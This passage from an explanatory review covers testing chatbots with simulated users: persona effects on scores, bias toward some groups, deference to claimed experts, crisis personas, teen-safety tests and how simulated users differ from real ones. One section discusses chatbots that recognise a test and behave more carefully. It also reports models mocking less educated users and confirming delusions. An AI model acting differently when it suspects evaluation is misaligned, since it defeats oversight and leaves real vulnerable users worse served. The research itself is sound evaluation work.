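The average difference is −0.30, so the chatbot's solve rate is 30 percentage points lower for the beginner. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.326. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 0.146, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.10. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect, even with 40 conversations.

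The uncertainty has two sources, which a simple formula separates:

Var(D) = [τ² + (σ_P² + σ_N²) / R] / n

Here τ² is the variance of the true effect across tasks, σ_P² and σ_N² are the variances of each user's results across runs of the same task, and R is the number of runs per user. In the invented example, variation between runs accounts for about 86% of the variance in the differences. Running each task 16 times instead of four would reduce the standard error to about 0.09. If the effect varied more between tasks, extra runs would help less and the tester would need more tasks.

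For customer service, Deng and colleagues ran each task three times with the neutral user and once with each persona. They calculated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 132 tasks at random from the original 132, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference each time. The interval reflects both variation between tasks and luck in individual runs. For one chatbot and one persona, it extends about six points on either side of the estimate. Claude Sonnet 5.5's drop of 12.4 points with a customer who wants reasons is therefore clear, but Kimi K3's rise of 1.5 points with the same customer could easily be due to chance.

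Testing eight customer personas on the 14 chatbots in the main analysis gives 112 comparisons. The researchers found apparently significant drops in 24 of them, whereas about three would be expected by chance if personas had no effect.

### Why the user changed the score

Averaged over the 20 chatbots, the gap between the users with the highest and lowest task scores was 9.0 points in customer service, 8.1 in programming, 7.0 in health, 3.1 in finance and 1.6 in maths. These gaps have very different causes.

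In health, every chatbot scored higher with "receptive, informed" patients than with "private, time-conscious" ones. The average difference on matched cases was 7.1 points (95% interval 6.4 to 7.8). The informed patients also revealed far more of their medical history. A chatbot can earn credit for information that a patient volunteers, so part of the difference reflects what the patient offered rather than how well the chatbot asked questions. But a good doctor should be able to draw information out of a reticent patient, and the gap shows that the chatbots often didn't do this.

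The simulated customers mostly changed how the conversation ended. Two personas each lowered the completion rate by more than seven points on average. One of them, a customer who gives up early, often left before the chatbot could pass the case to a manager. On the 34 tasks that require this step, completion fell from 71.6% with the neutral user to 47.7%. It is debatable whether a customer leaving should count as a failure by the chatbot.

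The other persona asks why the outcome happened and prolongs the conversation, which can lead the chatbot into mistakes. In one case, a customer's free-returns service had been removed by mistake. All 20 chatbots restored it, but when the customer asked why it had been removed, 17 passed the case to a manager, although the company's policy was to close it.

Finance personas raised the average score by about two points. Almost all of the gain came from marking criteria that are met if any reply covers them, which is how most of the criteria work. Longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to meet these criteria, and the neutral user left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for the personas. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the personas got better advice.

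The programming gap may be largely a marking error. The lowest-scoring persona wants detailed code with explicit data types, which can lead a chatbot to include a line that Python allows only near the top of a program. The marking software moved that line, which made valid programs crash. With Grok 4.6, this persona originally scored 63 out of 100, while an "examples-first minimalist" scored 93. After the researchers corrected the software, the scores were 92 and 93.

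They re-marked only 33 programs for this check, although all 242 programs containing the line had failed, and they did not change the main results. If nearly all of the 242 came from the same persona and a similar share of them passed after correction, the 8.1-point gap would disappear. Matching the tasks could not have prevented this, because the error affected some users' programs more than others'.

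Even the real effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers favoured tasks where the user mattered. For finance, they began with 361 questions and kept 97 on which different users had led to different results in earlier runs. They also favoured such tasks for programming and customer service.

### The same comparison with computer tasks

*PersonaCUABench* applies the idea to agents that use a web browser to find information or do things such as order food. Nine models attempted 74 tasks, each worded in five ways. One version was the original instruction, and the others were rewrites by four personas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. The table shows the average share of requirements that the agents met.

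| Who asks | Requirements met | Change from original | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 68.9% | – | – |
| Expert | 50.4% | −18.5 points | −24.0 to −13.5 |
| Practical user | 44.5% | −24.3 points | −30.2 to −18.7 |
| Young adult | 41.4% | −27.5 points | −32.6 to −22.5 |
| Older adult | 40.2% | −28.7 points | −34.3 to −23.2 |

These drops combine the effect of the persona with any effect of rewriting the instruction. The benchmark's neutral user answers the agent's questions but opens with the full original instruction. A persona's request may be vaguer, leave out requirements or add new ones. Any rewriting could lower the score, so a fairer baseline would be a user without a persona who also rewrites the instruction. The differences between the four personas are easier to interpret because all of them rewrote it.

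In 59.9% of the cases where a persona's request scored lower than the original, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. In 17.1%, it missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. This was more common for older adults (22.9%) than for experts (6.2%).

In another 11.2% of cases, the agent lost points for following the user's instructions. Some users asked to review a draft before the agent sent anything, but the automatic check counted the unfinished task as a failure. In one example, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before a job offer went out. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the task, although the user rated it 5 out of 5. Agents lost points this way more often with experts than with young adults, so correcting the check would probably widen the gap between the two groups.

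The ranking of the agents also depended on the type of user. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with the original instructions but seventh with older adults, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. Several agents had similar scores, so small changes in rank may be due to chance. Giving GPT-6 Astra the user's profile didn't solve the problem, since its score fell by 2.7 points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 on tasks that required an action. Making it ask a question first didn't help either, perhaps because agents seldom ask about requirements that the user has left out. Only 24% of their questions in the main experiment did so.

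### Separating one trait from another

Most personas combine several traits. The informed patient in the health tasks differs from the private one in medical knowledge, patience, initiative and concern for privacy, so the seven-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Changing one trait at a time makes the cause clearer.

Two pairs of patients in Deng and colleagues' health tasks differ only in how much they trust the doctor at first. Average scores differed by 0.17 points in one pair and 0.21 in the other, which suggests that initial trust matters little. But the evidence is weak, because the simulated patients may not have shown the trait in conversation, in which case it couldn't have affected the chatbot. The less trusting of the two private patients clearly showed only 17.9% of its assigned traits when it had the opportunity.

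Another approach is to change one part of a simulated user's instructions. Zhou and colleagues did this with replays of real conversations, keeping the opening message, the files and the chatbot the same. In one version they changed only the user's writing style, and in another they moved requirements that would have emerged later into the opening messages. They were testing ways to check simulated users, but this design could also show how each change affects a chatbot's score.

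Changing one trait at a time can miss how traits interact. Someone testing a chatbot about bicycles could create four simulated users by combining two levels of knowledge (beginner or expert) with two levels of openness (volunteers details or waits for questions). Expertise might help only when the user volunteers details, because an expert who volunteers nothing gives the chatbot no more information than a beginner who does the same.

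Testers also need to control for conversation length. If a persona asks three follow-up questions and the neutral user asks none, any difference in results could come from the persona or from the extra replies. The tester could have the neutral user ask three ordinary follow-up questions as well. In the finance tasks, this would show how much of the two-point gain remains when the chatbot gives both users the same number of replies.

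### Swapping the model that plays the user

A persona's effect may also depend on which language model plays it. In Deng and colleagues' travel tasks, the "concise planner" wants short, simple replies and a recap before making decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played this traveller, it expressed only 8.6% of these needs, and the task score fell by an average of 1.4 points across 19 chatbots. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the same traveller, it expressed 67.1% of them, and the score fell by 14.8 points. The Sol result comes from one chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5, so the chatbot could account for some of the difference. Still, a tester who used only Luna might wrongly conclude that this kind of user makes no difference.

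Few studies have tested whether chatbot rankings stay the same when a different model simulates the user. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots help people manage their emotions, used Qwen3-Max and then DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user. Each gave a higher score to its own model. Without those models, the two rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.93).

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that offer help before anyone asks for it. The researchers paired four assistants with three simulated users. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest share of its offers accepted with all three users, but that share was 80.0% with Qwen 3 4B as the user, 79.8% with GPT-5-mini and 49.5% with Claude itself. Acceptance rates measured with different simulated users therefore could not be compared.

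Other studies also found that scores depend on the simulated user. In *DV-World* (2026), which tests agents that make charts from data, the agents' performance depended heavily on the capability of the model playing the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that τ-bench scores are similarly sensitive to the simulated user, but it tested only one chatbot, GPT-4o, so it could not show whether changing the user changes how chatbots rank.

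The persona effect can change even when the ranking of chatbots stays the same. To check for this, a tester needs to run both the persona and the neutral user with each simulating model, then compare the gap between the two users' scores across models. If a new model raises both scores by ten points, the persona effect stays the same. The effect changes by ten points if only the neutral user's score rises, though every chatbot may keep its place in the ranking.

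## Testing whether a chatbot treats some users worse than others

Matched comparisons can also show whether a chatbot gives some groups of people worse or less safe help. The tester keeps the request the same and changes what the chatbot can tell about the person making it. The user's type can be stated, for example "I am a doctor", or enacted, meaning it shows only in how the user writes and behaves.

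### Stated and enacted types

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used a question from someone who had been losing weight for two days without knowing why and wanted to know whether to see a doctor. They signalled in several ways that this person was Black. One version added the note "User is a Black male". Another put the question into African American Vernacular English, so that it began "I done had unexplained weight loss". The note leaves the question unchanged, so it tests what the chatbot does with the added fact about the user. Dialect changes the wording of the question, so a chatbot might answer differently because of the grammar, without inferring anything about race. Many Black Americans also don't write this way.

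The researchers also used first names and earlier conversations as cues. They sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law, choosing questions where the user's race should make no difference. For each cue, they measured how far the answers shifted from those given to the same questions without a cue. Names and stated labels produced fairly similar shifts (a correlation of about 0.84), but the shifts produced by dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with the others. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users under some cues and White users under others, so a tester who used only one cue could have reported a bias in either direction.

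Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that stating an identity could matter more than writing like a member of the group. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Gemma, 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" than one who wrote "White" instead. When the user wrote in dialect and stated no race, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that explicit mentions of race trigger safety filters and that dialect gets around them.

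Judging by the paper's own counts, much of this may have a more ordinary explanation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural reply to half a sentence. Gemma evaded the request 630 times when the prompt described the user as Black, 424 times on average when it described the user as White or Singaporean, and 95 times when it contained no profile. More than half of the increase for the Black user therefore came from adding any profile at all. The gap between "Black" and "White" is still evidence of unequal treatment, because those prompts differed by one word. The gap between stating a user's type and enacting it through dialect is harder to interpret, because the dialect prompts also left out the user's job.

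### Targeted underperformance

Much of this work follows Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They used 817 questions on common misconceptions and 1,000 on school science.

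All three chatbots answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. The drop was largest for users who were both. The effects were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The researchers also read the refusals, and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English, and one said the question seemed too technical for the user's "life experiences in your small village".

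The village came from the biography, and the biographies are the study's main weakness. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these biographies exaggerate and caricature the people they describe. Claude may have been playing along with a caricature rather than showing contempt for real people with little schooling, though that would still be a fault. Few users tell their life story before asking a science question, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations can now build up a similar profile without the user repeating it.

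Most evidence about newer models comes from different tests. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied enacted fluency. Starting from 174,000 prompts in which real users had asked for help with writing, they produced 190,911 versions that varied in features such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The least fluent prompts received substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The answers mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, but not its spelling mistakes. Matching the user's style can help someone who wants a simple explanation, but it is less helpful to someone writing a job application in a second language, who presumably wants the application to be better written than the prompt.

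This supports the general concern about less fluent users but doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment. Tonneau and colleagues tested a more recent commercial model, but they varied race and gender, not education. The figures for Claude 3 Opus are therefore a poor guide to how current Claude models treat less educated people.

Enacted types also need careful matching because a less fluent or less expert user often gives the chatbot less information. In PersonaCUABench, for example, agents did worse for older adults than for experts partly because the older adults left out more requirements. A chatbot that fails to ask for missing details serves these users badly, but that is a different problem from giving them a worse answer to the same request.

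### Deference to claimed experts

A claim of expertise can also lead to worse answers if the supposed expert is wrong. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on medical exam questions they had previously answered correctly, this time adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was always the same, but it was attributed to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a qualified physician. Accuracy fell further as the person's rank rose.

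The same pattern appears in larger models. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from the least expert source and by 35.6 points when it came from the most expert. Correct endorsements also helped more when the source was more expert, so giving weight to expertise can be reasonable, since a physician is usually a better guide than a student. But a chatbot can't check whether the user is a physician, and a real physician who hopes the chatbot will catch a mistake gets the least protection.

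Some experiments said to be about the user's expertise actually test someone else's. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), the "authoritative" challenge attributes the wrong answer to an attending physician or a senior economist, not to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. But they gave an unsupported claim more weight when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Apparent flattery of the user may therefore be partly a general tendency to believe whatever the prompt contains, especially if it seems well supported.

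To isolate the effect of the credential, a tester needs a second user who makes the same wrong claim just as confidently but without the title. Persistence alone can sway a chatbot, as the contrarian's did in Deng and colleagues' finance task.

### Simulated users in crisis

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used 30 simulated personas to examine how a chatbot behaves as someone's condition worsens over an evening, which a single question can't show. They collected 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions from news stories, court documents and people's own accounts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of these cases into invented people. A co-author with doctoral training in clinical psychology reviewed the personas. Their delusions were of three kinds: beliefs that the chatbot was conscious or godlike, beliefs that the user had a spiritual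 mission, and beliefs tied to emotional dependence on the chatbot.

A Qwen model played each user for 16 turns, moving from casual conversation through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others. Each persona also had a matched version with the same distress but no delusion. Two raters with clinical psychology training checked a sample of the simulated users' messages against the instructions. They agreed closely with the intended level of distress (a weighted kappa of 0.81) and moderately on whether a delusion was present (0.57).

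Another Qwen model scored every reply for how far it confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm and whether it directed the user to professional or social support. Five trained annotators (two of the authors and three computer science students) checked these scores. Their agreement with the model ranged from 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Fewer than 5% of the replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for the three smaller open models. All six models stayed below 6% in the matched conversations, but that comparison is of little use because those users had no delusion to confirm.

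The scores for directing the user to help are more informative, because both versions of the user needed help. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B directed deluded users to help more often than the other models did. When the researchers told the weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models nearly always rated it as at least moderate in the final phase, with or without a delusion, so missing the distress does not fully explain why they directed deluded users to help less often. Telling the open models to look for a delusion and write advice on how to respond made them confirm delusions less often. But the models were unreliable at spotting delusions,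 and OLMo missed 80% of the messages that contained one.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on suicide risk. Of its 100 personas, 90 are at low, medium or high risk and 10 are at no risk. Clinicians chose these proportions, language models wrote the biographies and suggested opening phrases, and clinicians checked the final list. The judge answers up to 35 questions about specific failures, starting with the most serious, and rates five aspects of the conversation, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly and guided the user to human care.

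In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared an earlier version with clinicians' judgements. They ran 90 conversations between GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and users based on ten personas written by clinicians. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and 23.9% of their ratings were "High Potential for Harm". According to the automatic judge, the most common failure was not establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe, which happened in half of the conversations.

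Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and their consensus was 0.81. Both figures are good, but the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

The simulated users were less convincing than the scoring. Bentley and colleagues had instructed each one to disclose its suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, which is little better than guessing. This is a serious problem because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise. Simulated users who reveal more than intended make the test too easy, but they revealed too little about as often as too much, so the scores for reticent users are unreliable but not necessarily too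 high. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.89 out of 5 on average, and mentioned repetition as the least realistic part.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used clinical questionnaires to check personas that then talked to the companion app Replika. Two personas with depression scored 24 and 46 out of 63, which correspond to moderate and severe symptoms. These scores confirm that a model can express the right symptoms when asked about them. They are weaker evidence of whether the persona would mention those symptoms to a chatbot unprompted, as the disclosure problem in VERA-MH shows.

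### Testers posing as teenagers

People can also play vulnerable users, but Belli and colleagues decided against this because it raises ethical questions, costs more and can't keep up with new models. Their test reaches chatbots through a programming interface and scores only the text of the replies, so it can't show whether an app warns a parent, displays a pop-up or recognises that the user is a child.

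Human testers examined those features in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology. The testers first tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers on 18 August, they ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

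ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and, after the launch, encouraged users more often to talk to a trusted adult. But it did worse on prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses to these prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. The share that pointed the user to a particular kind of professional, such as a doctor or therapist, fell from 68% to 58%. The institute's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. That figure must count other kinds of referral too, since most of the responses didn't name a hotline.

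The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in some cases for an hour, and no parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics did trigger four alerts. On accounts registered to adults, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week that suggested a much younger user, and eventually claimed to be 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen mode.

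OpenAI rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Linking a parent's account can take several hours, and age prediction can take up to two weeks, as the company explained to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. OpenAI added that users get some extra protection while they wait, and that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period. Fowler replies that the alerts also failed well after the first few hours. (Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.)

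The four alerts fit both explanations. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, but the accounts with a long history had also had weeks to finish linking. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for several days and then holding the conversation about suicide. OpenAI's hotline data don't settle the other dispute, either. More teenagers may have seen a hotline because more of them were discussing a crisis, even if ChatGPT offered one less often per crisis conversation. The institute's before-and-after comparison avoids that problem by using the same prompts, but OpenAI may have changed something else in the meantime.

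Human testers can thus test the whole product, including the account, its history and the warnings outside the conversation. But like simulated users, they are limited by having to pretend. An adult playing a 13-year-old in crisis has to guess what the child would say, how soon and in what words, and can stop when the test is over. A fixed set of prompts makes the comparison fairer but leaves the tester little room to react as a frightened teenager might.

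### When the chatbot suspects a test

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real person. Simulated users provide many clues that they are part of a test, such as repetitive messages or a short biography placed before an exam question. Human testers can also reveal themselves, for example by opening a new account and immediately describing a crisis.

Language models sometimes remark, in their replies or in the reasoning before them, that they may be in a test. How often they do so depends on what counts as such a remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a scale that runs from no sign of awareness, through ambiguous hints and explicit recognition, to reasoning about how to look good to an evaluator. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) is broader and includes comments such as "this seems like an artificial scenario", which could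 simply be a fair description of a badly written persona. Counting remarks may also miss many cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Even if a chatbot says it suspects a test, that doesn't prove it changed its behaviour. A tester could check by rewriting the user's messages in one crisis conversation to sound like real users' messages, while keeping the facts and the danger the same. If the chatbot then voiced less suspicion and also directed the user to help less often, the original safety score was probably too high.

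Comparisons between user types can mislead when some types look more artificial than others. If a chatbot treats a conversation as a likely test mainly when the user is in severe distress, it may take extra care with those users. The test would then show them getting help as good as everyone else's, or better, even though real people in severe distress get worse help.

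## How simulated users compare with real ones

Simulated users usually don't behave like real ones, which makes it matter more if a chatbot identifies a conversation as a possible test. Researchers have given people and simulated users the same tasks, then compared what they wrote, how often the chatbot succeeded and how highly they rated it.

### Longer messages and more praise

Liu and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons, using a method they call realsim. They selected about 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. In each, the user sent at least four messages about a single task, such as planning a trip or applying for a job. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each played two of these users, one as "a human user" and one with a persona written for the task. The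 seventh was UserLM, the model trained on real users' messages.

The researchers compared the conversations on eight dimensions: length, requests, feedback, emotion, language, personal information, apparent knowledge and errors. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted simulated users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The prompted users also gave much more praise and said more about their invented relationships and plans. All but one of them made fewer language errors than real users.

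Such users are probably easier to help because the chatbot seldom has to work out what they mean or deal with their displeasure. Liu and colleagues warn that a chatbot tested with these users could look better than it is. The study compared only the users' behaviour, so its results don't show how much a chatbot's score would rise.

For behaviour that falls into categories, they used total variation distance. This adds up the differences between the two groups' shares and halves the result:

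TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose real users give no feedback in 80% of messages, complain in 15% and offer praise in 5%, while the simulated users' shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The distance is 40 points because 40% of the simulated messages would have to change category for the groups to match. The table gives this distance for four of the dimensions, and lower is better.

| Simulated user | Words per conversation | Requests | Feedback | Emotion | Personal information |
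|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, "a human user" | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task persona | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, "a human user" | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |

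The distances for personal information are hard to take literally because the shares may add up to more than 100%, since one conversation can mention a user's job, health and family. The distances are still useful for comparing simulated users with each other.

UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because its developers trained it on WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations. It wrote too little, partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and rejected any message longer than 25 words. A real user who pastes in a whole draft for correction would exceed that limit.

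The real conversations come from old logs, and people may write to chatbots differently now. They also include only conversations with at least four messages on one task, which leaves out everyone who got an answer immediately or gave up early.

### People playing the same customers

The logs don't record whether users got what they wanted, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares results as well as behaviour. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people for each task. They then ran 31 simulated users through the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent throughout.

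When people and GPT-4o played the same customers, 29% of the people's messages across all tasks had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o began with "Sure!", gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. The human conversation took eight turns and the simulated one took three.

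The researchers combine six scores from 0 to 100 into a User-Sim Index:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D₁ to D₄ describe the customer's behaviour. To score a particular behaviour, the researchers compare its rate among simulated users, M, with its rate among people, H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, calculated for groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's.

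The table compares UserLM with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 models. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D₁) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Amount and timing of information (D₂) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty (D₃) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
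| Reactions to errors (D₄) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek and people. DeepSeek is much closer to people on the agent's success rate, so the separate scores are more useful than the total to a tester who cares only about that rate. The behaviour scores are rough because they rely on matching words and patterns and mostly compare averages. A group of moderately polite customers could therefore score as well as a mixture of polite and rude ones.

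The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, completing up to 77.8%. The researchers attribute the higher rates to the simulated customers' tendency to volunteer information and keep cooperating when the agent made mistakes.

Simulated users were also too generous in their ratings. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average model's, overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

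The human baseline is the weak point because the participants were crowdworkers who acted out written instructions and lost nothing if the return or the flight change went wrong. GPT-5 also screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant strayed too far from the role or answered the survey carelessly, so the remaining participants may have been unusually diligent.

Acting may also have lowered the success rate. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Some may have forgotten a requirement in their instructions or accepted a substitute that the instructions ruled out. A real customer is less likely to forget what they want. The inflated success rates are good evidence that simulated customers differ from people playing the same role, but the gap with real customers could be larger or smaller.

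### Patients who choose too well

Bean and colleagues found a similar inflation when chatbots gave medical advice. Their simulated patients named relevant conditions far more often than people using the same chatbots, and chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people.

Simulated patients did better than people, but not by a constant amount that a tester could subtract. To check whether the same scenarios were easy for both groups, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the average scores for the ten scenarios, separately for each chatbot. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in the simulated score goes with a ten-point rise in the human one. The three slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level of care. Ten scenarios are too few for precise estimates, but none of the 95% intervals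 comes near 1.

One reason for the difference may be that people often failed to pick out a relevant condition when the chatbot mentioned one, which it did in 66% to 73% of the human conversations. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were correct only slightly more often, 38.7% of the time. GPT-4o, which played every simulated patient, identified a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it was given the scenario directly. As a patient, it was told that it had no medical knowledge, but it may still have used what it knew to choose among the chatbot's suggestions.

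The simulation left out the study's participants who had no chatbot and used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which was one of the study's most important findings. Simulated patients without a chatbot would not have been a fair equivalent, because GPT-4o would have used its own medical knowledge in place of a search engine.

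These participants were acting too, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. The simulation used just one model from 2024 with a short prompt, so newer simulated patients might imitate people better or worse.

### What happens when the chatbot disagrees

In comparisons so far, simulated users have seemed too agreeable, but those based on newer models can be too disagreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulated user received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message, which Huang compared with the real user's. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted or rejected the chatbot's claim, or insisted on their own position.

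| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of the conversations, compared with almost 1,800 for the GPT models. Even so, the table shows both how often each model pushed back and how much that depended on the chatbot's attitude, which a single average would combine. Opus pushed back far more often than real users, but like them it did so much more after a challenge. Luna's overall rate was closer to the human one but didn't change with the chatbot's attitude.

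Luna responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged to be false, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

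A simulated user like Luna pushes back mostly when the chatbot is wrong, so the chatbot is often right to give in. This makes it hard to use such a user to test whether the chatbot would keep a correct answer when a stubborn person disagrees.

How much Luna differs from real users depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages complained that the chatbot had misunderstood, often starting with something like "I meant", compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. If all of these count as pushback, Luna's response to challenges looks about like real users'. Huang estimates that around half of them are disguised insistence, which would shrink the difference but not remove it. Luna's sensitivity to the facts appeared under every definition of pushback. However, language models did all the labelling, and the judge that scored the messages, GPT-6.1 Sol, also played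 one of the users.

Showing Luna three real replies from similar situations moved its overall pushback rate closer to the human rate, but it still pushed back about as often after endorsements as after challenges. It seems to have learned from the examples how people write but not when they object.

### Do more detailed personas help?

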